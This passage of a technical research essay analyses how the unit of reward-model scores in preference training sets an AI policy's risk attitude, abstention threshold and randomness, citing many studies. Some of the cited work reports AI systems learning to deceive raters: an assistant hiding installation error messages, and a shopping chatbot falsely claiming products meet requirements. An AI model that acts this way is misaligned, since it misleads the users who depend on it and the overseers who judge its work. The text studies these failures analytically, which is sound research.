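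It is also unclear what a language model's choice frequencies measure. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to pick the option labeled "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference. They average over both orders, which turns such a choice into a 50% frequency, and found that this made the utilities fit much better. But if a model always chose the better outcome when the gap was large and always answered "A" when it was small, this averaging would produce only frequencies of 0%, 50% and 100%. The spacing of the model's scores would then depend on which pairs had gaps small enough for it to answer "A" by default.

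Mazeika and colleagues compared their utilities across changes of language, punctuation and wording, and reported high correlations. But a high correlation is only weak evidence that the spacing between utilities stayed the same. For the four answers W, V, H and C, the scores and the worths have a correlation of 0.92, yet averaging the scores and averaging the worths lead to opposite choices about the C/W gamble. Larger changes of wording also had larger effects. When others reran the released code on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and reworded each option to state what would happen to the people in the other option, the models' apparent preferences between lives of different religions and nationalities became much weaker.

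### Later tests of language models

A follow-up, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), repeated the comparisons of sure outcomes on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The comparisons covered religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. The paper then used the rankings in experiments on behaviour, and its subtitle calls the result a "utility-behavior gap".

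The high accuracy measures only how well the utilities order the outcomes. A prediction counts as correct if the outcome with the higher utility is preferred, so squaring or exponentiating a set of positive utilities would not change the accuracy.

Results on the vNM axioms are mixed. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that larger models largely satisfy expected utility, but also reports that a 2026 test of all four axioms found widespread violations. Models that reasoned more before answering violated the axioms less. These findings are compatible because the average error can be fairly small even if many individual choices break an axiom. They also suggest that a language model's risk attitude may depend on how long it reasons, in which case scores from quick comparisons might not match its choices between gambles after longer reasoning.

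Other researchers measure language models' risk attitudes directly from gambles. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offers models contracts to accept or decline, and asks them how likely they are to succeed. The confidence at which a model switches from declining to accepting is its point of indifference, like p in the standard gamble, and a series of such points gives its vNM utility for money. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits many kinds of utility curve to models' risky choices, and warns that a curve is informative about risk attitude only if it predicts those choices well.

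The largest of these studies, *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), covers 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It uses two surveys, two sets of lotteries and four sets of dilemmas, and repeats most questions ten times. If the same models also compared the lotteries' prizes in pairs, their choices would give a Bradley–Terry score for each prize. Plotting these scores against utilities measured from the lotteries would show directly whether the two are linearly related. Models that always prefer the larger of two sums would need prizes that are harder to rank than money.

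## When the compared outputs are themselves uncertain

In the running example, raters can see at a glance that W is wrong and C is correct. In practice, raters often can't tell whether advice is sound or whether code will work, so even a fixed text has uncertain consequences. One could therefore object that raters compare gambles all the time, and that their choices already reflect their risk attitude. Whether this justifies averaging scores depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

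### Three layers of chance

The rater may be uncertain about something already settled, such as whether an answer to a factual question is right, because they haven't checked it. The environment may also be random, so that even someone who knows everything about the output can't predict the result. For example, a script that calls an unreliable server might fail on one run in ten. Finally, the policy's sampling can yield C on one run and W on the next.

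A score can reflect the rater's uncertainty, because the rater takes it into account when choosing. It can also reflect randomness in the environment if the rater judges a script by reading it, although a rater who runs the script once sees only one result. But raters who compare two finished texts never see the probabilities with which the policy produces them. Those probabilities enter later, when training averages scores over the policy's outputs.

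Suppose the rater has a vNM utility u and follows one of Dagsvik's models. An output y with uncertain consequences then receives the score

s(y) = h(E[u | y])

where E averages over the consequences that the rater considers possible and h is an increasing function. A policy π receives the average of h(E[u | y]) over its outputs. Uncertainty about consequences is therefore inside h, and the policy's sampling is outside. The two are interchangeable only if h is linear.

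### A rater who is 70% sure

Let X be a specific answer that the rater can't check but is 70% sure is correct. To this rater, X is a gamble with a 70% chance of C and a 30% chance of W. Three of the raters who agreed on every finished output disagree about X:

| vNM utility | How often the rater picks X over H | Resulting score of X | Confidence in X at which the rater would pick it 53% of the time |
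| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w (Rater B) | 68% | 2.95 | 35% |
| ln w = s (Rater A) | 53% | 2.31 | 70% |
| −1/w | 25% | 1.12 | 94% |

The score of X depends on risk attitude, as the objection predicts. But if a policy produces C 70% of the time and W 30% of the time, and raters can tell the two apart, its average score is 2.31 for all three raters, although the chance of a correct answer is the same as before. The cautious rater, whose utility is −1/w, scores X far below the hedged answer's 2.20. Because the policy's average is above 2.20, training would still favour a lottery that this rater rejects.

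A developer could infer something about raters' risk attitudes from choices like these if the comparisons recorded how confident the raters were, but they don't. If raters pick X over H 53% of the time, they could be 70% sure and resemble Rater A, 35% sure and resemble Rater B, or 94% sure and cautious. Manski (2004) makes the same point about economic data in *Measuring Expectations*: observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, so researchers should measure expectations directly.

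Asking raters how sure they are would help, but might not be enough. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people prefer known odds to unknown ones. A rater might therefore reject an answer they judge 70% likely to be correct but accept a policy with a stated success rate of 70%.

Beliefs may also help explain how reward models treat expressions of doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added "I'm not entirely sure" to answers and scored them with five reward models. All five preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with the phrase added. Adding the phrase to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at ranking them above wrong ones by 22.6% on average. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) had earlier found a similar bias in human preference data, where raters disfavoured expressions of uncertainty but did not favour expressions of certainty.

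Raters who can't check an answer might reasonably treat an admission of doubt as evidence against it. If the admission lowers Rater A's confidence in the answer from 70% to 50%, Rater A's score for it falls from 2.31 to 1.65. A dislike of hedging could produce the same drop.

### When the policy knows more, or less

A reward model trained on Rater A's choices gives about 2.31 to every answer that looks like X, whether it is true or false. A policy that can distinguish true answers from false ones gains no reward by doing so, because the specific answer scores higher than the hedge in either case. If the rater had been only 60% sure, X would score 1.98, and the policy would learn to hedge even on questions it could answer correctly.

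*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for raters who see only part of what an AI system did. These raters form a belief about the rest and, like Rater A, choose according to the difference between two expected returns. The reward model then learns the return a rater would expect after seeing the visible part, and training maximizes how good the behaviour looks to the rater.

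In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the rater interprets a log without errors optimistically, the assistant learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that if raters' observations depend deterministically on what happened, a policy that is best by the learned return but not truly optimal must, compared with the optimal policy, lead raters to overestimate it more, sacrifice true return to make them underestimate it less, or both.

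The gap between learned and true returns disappears if the rater knows exactly which policy produced the behaviour and reasons perfectly about it, a case Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. Knowing the rater's beliefs is not always enough for the developer to recover the true returns. If every specific answer looks 70% likely to be correct to the rater, comparisons determine only 0.7·G(C) + 0.3·G(W), where G(C) and G(W) are the returns for correct and wrong answers. Adding 3 to G(C) and subtracting 7 from G(W) leaves this sum unchanged.

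Raters could instead see what happens before they choose. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated shoppers who relied on a chatbot's advice. A purchase that failed the shopper's requirement had a utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0. When the rater, a language model, judged the advice immediately, training raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero. The trained chatbot falsely claimed, for example, that products had the resolution a customer wanted. When the rater first saw a simulated outcome, both satisfaction and utility rose. The method also improved both in a study with human participants.

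Hindsight removes raters' mistaken beliefs, but it also removes information about their attitudes to risk. Suppose raters learn whether X was correct before comparing it with H. All three raters in the table then choose X 75% of the time if it was correct and 10% of the time if it was wrong. If 70% of such answers are correct, X wins 55.5% of comparisons, and a reward model given only the text assigns X a score of 2.42, whichever kind of rater supplied the data.

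The policy can also have less information than the rater. A doctor who rates medical answers may recognize C and W immediately, without considering how hard C was to produce. As in the running example, the policy's choice is then a gamble even though the doctor's comparisons involve none.

### One realized path and many possible ones

Robots and software agents act over many steps, and raters often compare short clips of their behaviour. Each clip shows one path the agent took. If the agent made the same decisions again, it may follow a different path because the environment is random.

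Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that judging a clip by the reward it collected can favour bad decisions with lucky results, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. They propose judging it by regret instead. The regret of a step is

V*(state) − Q*(state, action)

where V* is the expected future reward under optimal behaviour, and Q* is the expected future reward if the agent takes this action and then behaves optimally. Since Q* averages over what the environment might do, luck doesn't affect regret.

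Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed a third score, which adds the rater's estimate of future reward from the clip's last state to the reward already collected. The three scores differ in an example adapted from Knox and colleagues. A safe action yields 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10:

| Clip | Reward collected | Regret (lower is better) | Reward plus expected future value |
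| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe action | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Risky action, clip ends before the result | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Risky action, win | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Risky action, loss | −10 | 0 | −10 |

If the prize were 9, the safe action would be better on average. Raters who judge completed clips by collected reward and make no errors would still rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last. Raters who judge by regret would switch to preferring the safe action. Knox and colleagues connect this difference to vNM utility, because raters compare lotteries when they judge by regret and outcomes when they judge by collected reward. In this example, though, an error-free choice by regret shows only whether the prize is above or below 10.

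Regret also depends on the rater's beliefs about the environment. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that the robot can leave a grid on the left and reappear on the right, so they prefer a clip that ends at the left edge. An algorithm that models the choice as regret, but uses the true layout, assigns a large reward to moving left. An algorithm that fits reward and expected future value separately can attribute the preference to the person's estimate of the future.

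Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people with the same goal but different beliefs about the walls of a grid. Their method recovered the same reward function from both, and needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method can separate goals from beliefs because clips show some results directly. An answer that a rater can't check shows no results, so its score consists entirely of expected future value.

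They also argue that learning a reward function doesn't require comparisons of lotteries, because a long path can serve as one. The share of time the path spends in each state takes the place of a probability. However, they assume that people rank lotteries by a long-run expected total of rewards, which makes good results 70% of the time worth as much as a 70% chance of good results throughout. A person who is averse to risk over the whole path would prefer the first.

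Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted human preferences better than collected reward did, but they tested this in a task without random transitions. In such tasks, regret ranks clips with the same starting point in the same order as reward plus expected future value does, so the result doesn't show whether people discount luck.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, added tunnels with random exits to a similar task and varied the question they asked participants. One version asked which path "reflects better decision-making", to encourage judgement by regret. With ten people per condition, neither alternative question produced a statistically significant shift toward the kind of judgement it was meant to encourage. They suggest collecting both kinds, since one shows that winning a lottery is better than losing and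 the other that buying a ticket is a mistake.

### The car near the cliff

A rater may also have to consider whether the agent can repeat what a clip shows. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short route along a cliff or a longer one away from it. The short route is better if the car drives perfectly, but a rater should prefer the longer one if the trained car may fail to copy the short route exactly or may drive badly afterwards. Regret does not account for this danger because it assumes optimal behaviour after each step.

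Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal policy in the regret formula with the policy that the rater expects training to produce. Ideally, the rater's beliefs lead to the best policy that training can reach. They prove that misjudging the value of one action by δ lowers expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, if the preferences are error-free and over single steps, and the policy is consistent with all of them. At γ = 0.9, this bound is 10δ.

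They tested the idea in a small grid with a goal and two cliffs, using simulated raters and agents that sometimes acted at random. Agents usually did best when the raters had correct beliefs about the randomness. With 50% random actions, the average return was −7.36 when raters knew the rate and −8.45 when they assumed perfect control. At 10%, however, the return was higher when raters wrongly assumed perfect control (3.11) than when they knew the rate (1.47).

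In the human study, participants compared faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of videos, all of which showed legal driving. Some had first watched the car drive well, and others had watched it crash. Those who saw the crashes favoured cautious driving more (p = 0.015), but the effect was small (Cliff's delta of 0.31), and neither group differed significantly from participants who saw no introductory video. The analysis covered 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited, and included only answers given with extremely high reported confidence. The study supports the claim that beliefs about an agent affect preferences, but it is weak evidence of how much they do so in ordinary data collection.

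Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour as training proceeds. This suits methods that treat preferences as judgements about decisions, but a developer who averages scores for completed paths can end up counting the same risk twice. Suppose the cliff route is worth 10 when the car completes it and −100 when it falls, which happens 4% of the time. The route is worth 5.6 on average, slightly more than a longer route worth 5. A rater who allows for the falls might score even a successful drive at 5.6. Averaging 5.6 for the 96% of drives that succeed with −100 for the 4% that fall gives about 1.4, so training would choose the longer route.

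## How the unit of the score sets the odds a policy accepts

A policy that can answer a factual question with a specific claim often can't tell whether the claim is right. Let p be the chance that it is. If the policy commits itself, the output is C with probability p and W otherwise, so the average score is p · s(C) + (1 − p) · s(W). If it hedges, the score is s(H) every time. Committing has the higher average when p is above

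p* = (s(H) − s(W)) / (s(C) − s(W))

A policy's acceptance threshold is the chance of the good result above which it prefers a gamble to the safe output. The standard gamble measures the corresponding threshold set by a person's utilities, so the policy accepts the same gambles as that person only if the two thresholds are equal.

Rescaling the scores or adding a constant leaves p* unchanged, but averaging a different quantity changes it. In the running example, that quantity could be each output's log-odds, its worth, or its chance of beating W. The chance of beating W is 50% for W itself, 90% for H and 96.4% for C, so averaging it gives a p* of 0.40/0.464, or about 0.86.

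To compare the consequences, suppose the policy knows how likely each of its specific answers is to be correct, and that over many questions these chances range evenly from 0 to 100%:

| Quantity averaged | Acceptance threshold | Specific answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worth | 0.31 | 69 | 24 |
| Log-odds score | 0.67 | 33 | 5.6 |
| Chance of beating W | 0.86 | 14 | 1.0 |

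The raters' comparisons are the same in every row, but a developer who averages worths gets about 25 times as many wrong answers as one who averages the chance of beating W. (The opponent matters too, since the chance of beating C gives a threshold of 0.46.)

### Neutral in log-odds

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes maximizing expected return as risk-neutral. The term comes from gambles for money, where a risk-neutral person cares only about the average number of dollars. Someone who cared only about the average logarithm of their wealth would turn down many gambles that a risk-neutral person accepts, so "risk-neutral" has a definite meaning only when the unit is specified.

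A policy trained to maximize the average Bradley–Terry score is risk-neutral in log-odds. Anywhere on the scale, it is indifferent between keeping its current score and taking an even chance of gaining or losing one unit. Gaining a unit multiplies the odds of beating any fixed rival by about 2.72, and losing one divides them by the same factor. The policy is risk-averse in worth, because it prefers H to an even chance of C or W even though the gamble has a higher average worth. But it is risk-seeking in the chance of beating W. It prefers a gamble with a 70% chance of C and a 30% chance of W, which beats W 82.5% of the time on average, to a hedge that beats W 90% of the time.

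The scores are in log-odds because developers fit them with a logistic curve, not because raters chose that unit. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* calls an agent's attitude to risk an underappreciated part of alignment and notes that people's attitudes vary and are sometimes extreme. It also warns that reckless agents could expose their developers to legal and moral liability. Developers who average the scores without considering the unit set a risk attitude by accident and apply it to every user.

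*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) objects that alignment to an average person has "no language for the tails where harm actually occurs". An average of scores does include rare harms, but it counts each one according to its score, which may greatly understate how bad the harm is.

### A rare disaster

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a full disk. The agent could delete only temporary files, which frees a little space, or delete everything that looks unused, which usually frees far more but sometimes destroys the only copy of the user's work. Raters who compare the results prefer the modest clean-up to the lost work 99.9% of the time, a score gap of ln 999, or 6.91. They prefer the successful thorough clean-up to the modest one 90% of the time, a gap of ln 9, or 2.20.

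The acceptance threshold is 6.91/(6.91 + 2.20), or 0.76, so training favours the thorough clean-up as long as the chance of destroying the work is below 24%. At a 20% chance, the thorough clean-up scores 0.38 higher on average than the modest one. A user who asked for ten such clean-ups would have an 89% chance of losing work at least once.

The scores make losing the work only 3.1 times as bad as the extra disk space is good. Even if more reliable raters preferred the modest clean-up to the lost work 99.9999% of the time, the policy would still accept up to a 14% chance of losing the work. For the policy to reject every chance above 1%, the score gap between the modest clean-up and the lost work would have to be 99 times the 2.20 gained from the extra disk space. Raters would then have to choose the lost work less than once in 10⁹⁴ comparisons.

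Using other units greatly changes the accepted risk here too. A policy that maximizes average worth would accept up to an 89% chance of disaster. One that maximizes the chance of beating the lost work would accept only 0.2%, because the modest clean-up already beats it nearly every time and the thorough one can raise that chance only slightly.

### How fitting shrinks large gaps

The 24% figure assumes the reward model learns both gaps exactly. In practice, noisy or scarce labels often shrink the large gap more than the small one, which raises the chance of disaster that the policy accepts.

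Suppose raters answer at random 2% of the time. The modest clean-up then beats the lost work in 98.9% of comparisons, and the thorough one beats the modest one in 89.2%. The score gaps fall to 4.50 and 2.11, and the chance of disaster the policy accepts rises to 32%. If 10% of answers are random, the gaps are 2.93 and 1.82, and the policy accepts a 38% chance. Label smoothing, which trains on every label as if it had a small chance of being wrong, has the same effect even when raters never answer at random. Treating each label as 99% reliable reduces the gaps exactly as much as 2% of random answers.

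A developer could instead correct for random answers by including them in the model of the rater. Using the true rate of random answers restores the gap of 6.91, but the estimate is very sensitive to the rate assumed. If the true rate is 2%, assuming 1.5% gives a gap of 5.64, and assuming 2.2% gives an infinite one, because the modest clean-up wins more often than would be possible at the assumed rate. In this range, the estimated gap depends more on the developer's guess about the rate of random answers than on how bad the raters think it is to lose the work.

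Sparse labels cause a related problem. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that a single comparison fits best with an infinite gap, so something other than the data has to keep the gap finite, such as a penalty on large scores. Suppose training adds half the square of each gap to the total loss, and the data include 1,000 comparisons between the two successful clean-ups, 900 of them in favour of the thorough one. The fitted gap between those two is 2.17, close to the true value. The gap between the modest clean-up and the lost work depends heavily on how many comparisons include the disaster:

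| Comparisons with the lost work | Wins for the modest clean-up | Fitted gap | Accepted chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 1.63 | 57% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.36 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 5.09 | 30% |

Disasters are rare in ordinary data, so their gaps shrink most. A real reward model can also learn about lost files from examples of other kinds of damage, which would make the problem less severe than it appears in the table.

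Gaps in actual reward models can also be too large. Fein and colleagues measured the average gap between chosen and rejected outputs on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. For three models that share a training pipeline but start from different language models, the averages were 3.7, 10.7 and 20.2. Read as log-odds, 20.2 means one reversal in about 600 million comparisons, which no set of human labels could support. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction associated with hedging from the models' internal states, the average of 20.2 fell to 5.2, but accuracy on the benchmark changed by less than one point in all three models. Accuracy therefore reveals little about the size of the gaps. The averages don't show whether acceptance thresholds changed, because shrinking every gap by the same factor would leave the thresholds where they were.

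### Separate treatment of safety

Developers can reply that they don't leave disasters to a preference score. They often train models to refuse dangerous requests, block some actions by rule, or train a separate cost model to recognize harmful outputs. With a cost model, training can maximize

E[s] subject to P(harmful output) ≤ ε

for some limit ε. If the limit is 0.1% on each task, the agent has to reject the thorough clean-up whenever it is more likely than that to destroy the user's work, whatever the scores are. The developer now sets the tolerated risk directly, in a unit that people understand.

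Some evidence suggests that this works. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, combined preference comparisons with separate safety feedback in simulated control tasks. Their method consistently learned safe policies with high rewards and outperformed methods that had access to the true rewards and costs. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) gives guarantees for constrained training with Bradley–Terry scores and for an objective based on the probability of being preferred.

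The scores still affect where a policy takes risks within the limit. If the 0.1% limit applies to the average over all tasks, a policy can take a 5% risk on one task in fifty and none on the others. It gains most by taking the risk where the score rises most per unit of risk, so the spacing of the scores determines which users bear that risk.

If developers train the cost model on comparisons of which output is more harmful, its scores are also log-odds, so a limit on their average is not a limit on the chance of harm. A cost model that classifies each output as harmful or harmless avoids this problem, because the average of its labels is the fraction of outputs it labels harmful.

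Rules and cost models also cover only the harms that developers thought to include. A wrong date in an essay or a failed attempt to fix a program would rarely count as a safety violation, so for everyday risks like these, the policy still weighs the possible results by their scores.

### Policies trained with known thresholds

The formula for p* predicts what an ideal policy would do, but real training might not follow it. Experiments with hand-set rewards can test whether it does, because the researcher knows the threshold in advance.

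Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, rewarded models with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They trained a small model on logic puzzles with different values of λ. With λ = 0, it almost never abstained and was wrong about 15% of the time. With λ = 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. With λ = 20, it abstained on everything. For a larger model on competition mathematics, raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and increased abstentions from almost none to 34%.

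Using the wrong threshold lowered the average reward. On the puzzles, the model trained with λ = 0 averaged 0.84 when errors carried no penalty, but −2.36 when each error carried a penalty of 20. The model trained with λ = 10 averaged 0.56 at the higher penalty.

Bradley–Terry scores also imply a value of λ. Subtracting 2.20 from each score in the running example and dividing by 1.10 gives C = 1, H = 0 and W = −2, so averaging the scores is equivalent to training with λ = 2. Averaging the worths is equivalent to training with λ = 0.44, and averaging the chance of beating W is equivalent to training with λ = 6.2. In the disk example, the scores imply λ = 3.1 for destroying the user's work. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest λ = 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis.

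*TIAR* (2026) shows that people can set a threshold without noticing, even when they write the rewards themselves. It points out that a common three-level reward for correct, abstaining and wrong answers implicitly fixes the threshold at 0.5. The paper instead makes the reward for abstaining depend on how often the model succeeds at the question. Under its formula, abstaining and attempting are still equally good when half the attempts succeed, because both have an average reward of 0.

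Small changes in the safe option's reward can greatly change how often a policy chooses it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one model abstained on none of the medical multiple-choice questions when the reward for "I don't know" was −0.5, and on all of them when it was 0.3. A stronger model abstained on 41% at the higher reward, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. On open-ended questions the reward had little effect, because the models rarely produced "I don't know" and training can only reinforce a hedge that the policy sometimes produces.

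Training can also move a policy toward the same option on all questions, instead of teaching it to choose question by question. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) study this in *Honesty Is a Race*, using a model that initially solves about 70% of a set of school mathematics problems. At that success rate, answering and abstaining have the same average reward when the penalty λ is about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended up abstaining on nearly all the problems, including many it could have solved. With a penalty of about 2.9, it kept answering, even though its initial success rate slightly favoured abstaining.

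Bottman and Oblomkov attribute such exceptions to changes in the success rate during training. In related experiments on formal logic, they compared rewarding valid attempts with rewarding random attempts at the initial success rate. Below the threshold, all nine runs with random rewards abandoned the risky option, while five of the nine matching runs that rewarded valid attempts kept it, because the model's attempts became valid more often. They also show that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation moves the threshold. The formula for p* therefore predicts the direction of training fairly well, but not exactly where a policy ends up.

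### How reward models score doubt

With a learned reward model, the researcher has to infer the threshold from the scores. Fein and colleagues found a bias against hedged answers, which suggests that the threshold can be extremely low. However, on a set of trivia questions, one of their models scored the hedged version of wrong answers higher than the unhedged version 62.6% of the time.

On mathematics questions, one of the strongest models preferred a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When a hedge scores below a wrong answer, p* is negative, and the policy scores higher by answering directly than by hedging, even if its answer is certain to be wrong.

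If the direct version of an answer scores higher than the hedged version whether the answer is right or wrong, the direct version has the higher average score at every level of confidence, and no increasing transformation of the scores can change that. This is a more basic error than poor spacing between scores. Such results show that reward models encourage bluffing, but not that log-odds are the wrong unit.

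Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found the same kind of error for numerical confidence. They added a random confidence rating to each output and found that reward models preferred high ratings on good and bad outputs alike. Language models stated higher confidence after training with reinforcement learning or DPO. Leng and colleagues then trained the reward model further to prefer high confidence on good outputs and low confidence on bad ones. In one test on school mathematics, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

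Once the reward model ranks the confidence ratings correctly, the sizes of the score differences matter again. Let g be the score gained by stating high confidence on a correct answer, and l the score lost by doing so on a wrong one. To maximize expected score, the policy should state high confidence when the chance of being correct is above l/(g + l). The extra training teaches the reward model which rating to prefer in each case, but not how much worse false confidence is than needless doubt. If the reward model makes g and l equal, the threshold is 50%.

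### Risk-taking after preference training

Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023) address the question most directly in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They designed gridworlds, simple environments in which an agent moves between squares, to test whether an agent trained on preferences shares its user's attitude to risk, and applied the tests to an agent that Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. They conclude that the comparisons may contain no information about risk because of how the queries are built, and that the learning algorithm doesn't explicitly represent risk. Their conference abstract reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how far the agent's gambles were from what users wanted.

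Evidence from language models is less direct and mixed. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four open models. After preference optimization, the gap by which the models' probabilities for their chosen answers to multiple-choice questions exceeded their accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. But the same stage improved their decisions about when to risk an answer, as measured by a scoring rule that penalized errors.

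*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested whether models decline questions that have no good answer. It followed one model family through each stage of training and found that the final stage, which used rewards from automatic checks, made abstention worse. That stage doesn't use preference scores, so they can't be the only source of a finished model's overconfidence.

Preference training can also make a model more cautious. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used DPO to train a model that describes images, with another language model as the judge. On one benchmark, the count of phrases such as "appears to be" rose from 649 to 1,252, and "seems to be" became almost four times as common. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow requests, can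 make them choose "Unknown" on questions they could answer. Both results suggest that whether training makes a model more or less cautious depends on the judge and the data, as the formula for p* implies. If the judge favors hedged answers, s(H) rises and so does the threshold.

Users can't reliably correct a bad threshold by stating another one in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that each wrong answer would lose them between 1 and 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, whatever the penalty. In Moon's experiments, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Moon also cites a study in which four frontier models abstained more as the required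 confidence rose, though at 75% and above they still scored worse than a model that always abstained.

A developer could test the effect of the score's unit more directly. The reward model's scores for W, H and C on a set of factual questions give a predicted p* for each question. The developer could train a policy on those scores, then estimate its chance of being correct on new questions of the same kind by making it answer each one repeatedly without hedging. The policy's observed threshold is the chance of being correct at which it stops hedging when hedging is allowed. If this threshold matches the predicted p*, retraining the policy on worths instead of scores should lower the threshold from about 0.67 to 0.31 on questions like the running example, with no new comparisons from raters.

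## How the score shapes the randomness of a regularized policy

Suppose now that the policy can identify the right answer, so it can reliably produce W, H or C and the score of each is certain. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is still a mixture of the three, and a short formula gives the proportions.

### The best policy under a penalty

For a single prompt, training looks for the distribution π that maximizes E[s(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). The best one is

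π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(s/β)]

Here E_ref is the average over the reference policy's outputs, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for s(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

E[s] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique best policy, and its value is β ln Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this optimum and several related results from a similar identity. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it with calculus instead. At the optimum, s(y) − β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every output, so moving a little probability from one output to another gains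 nothing.

A weaker reference policy than before might answer C 20% of the time, H 30% and W 50%. At β = 1, exp(s/β) is the worth, so multiplying each probability by the answer's worth gives 0.2 × 27 = 5.4, 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Dividing by their sum, 8.6, gives 63% C, 31% H and 6% W. At β = 0.5 the worths are squared, and the regularized policy answers C 85.5% of the time, H 14.2% and W 0.3%.

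Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that calculating π* exactly requires a list of all available outputs. Nobody has this list for a language model, so training can only approximate π*. DPO has the same optimum, as Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*.

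### The unit of the score and β

The scores and β enter the formula only through the ratio s/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and doubling both changes nothing. The randomness of a regularized policy therefore depends on the unit of the scores relative to β, unlike acceptance thresholds, which don't depend on the unit.

Developers can easily overlook the effect of score scale when they replace one reward model with another. For the reward models that Fein and colleagues measured, an average score gap of 3.7 would multiply the reference odds by about 40 at β = 1, and a gap of 20.2 would multiply them by about 590 million. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately use β to correct the scale, dividing the reward model's scores by it.

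Because Bradley–Terry gaps are log-odds, β = 1 has a simple interpretation:

π*(C)/π*(H) = (π_ref(C)/π_ref(H)) × (P(C preferred to H)/P(H preferred to C))

When β = 1, multiplying the reference odds of 2 to 3 by the raters' odds of 3 to 1 gives 2 to 1, so the policy answers C twice as often as H. For other values of β, the raters' odds are first raised to the power 1/β.

That power is usually large. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of raters prefer one of two outputs and the reference policy is neutral, then at β = 0.1 the best policy produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. In the running example, it answers C 99.997% of the time. It would produce H and C equally often only if H were 59,049 times as likely as C under the reference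 policy.

At β = 1, by contrast, the reference policy can outweigh the raters' preferences. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt, the reference model often gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preference probabilities were closer to even. The researchers suspect that differences in length cause this imbalance, since each additional word makes a particular text less likely.

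### Curvature and scale

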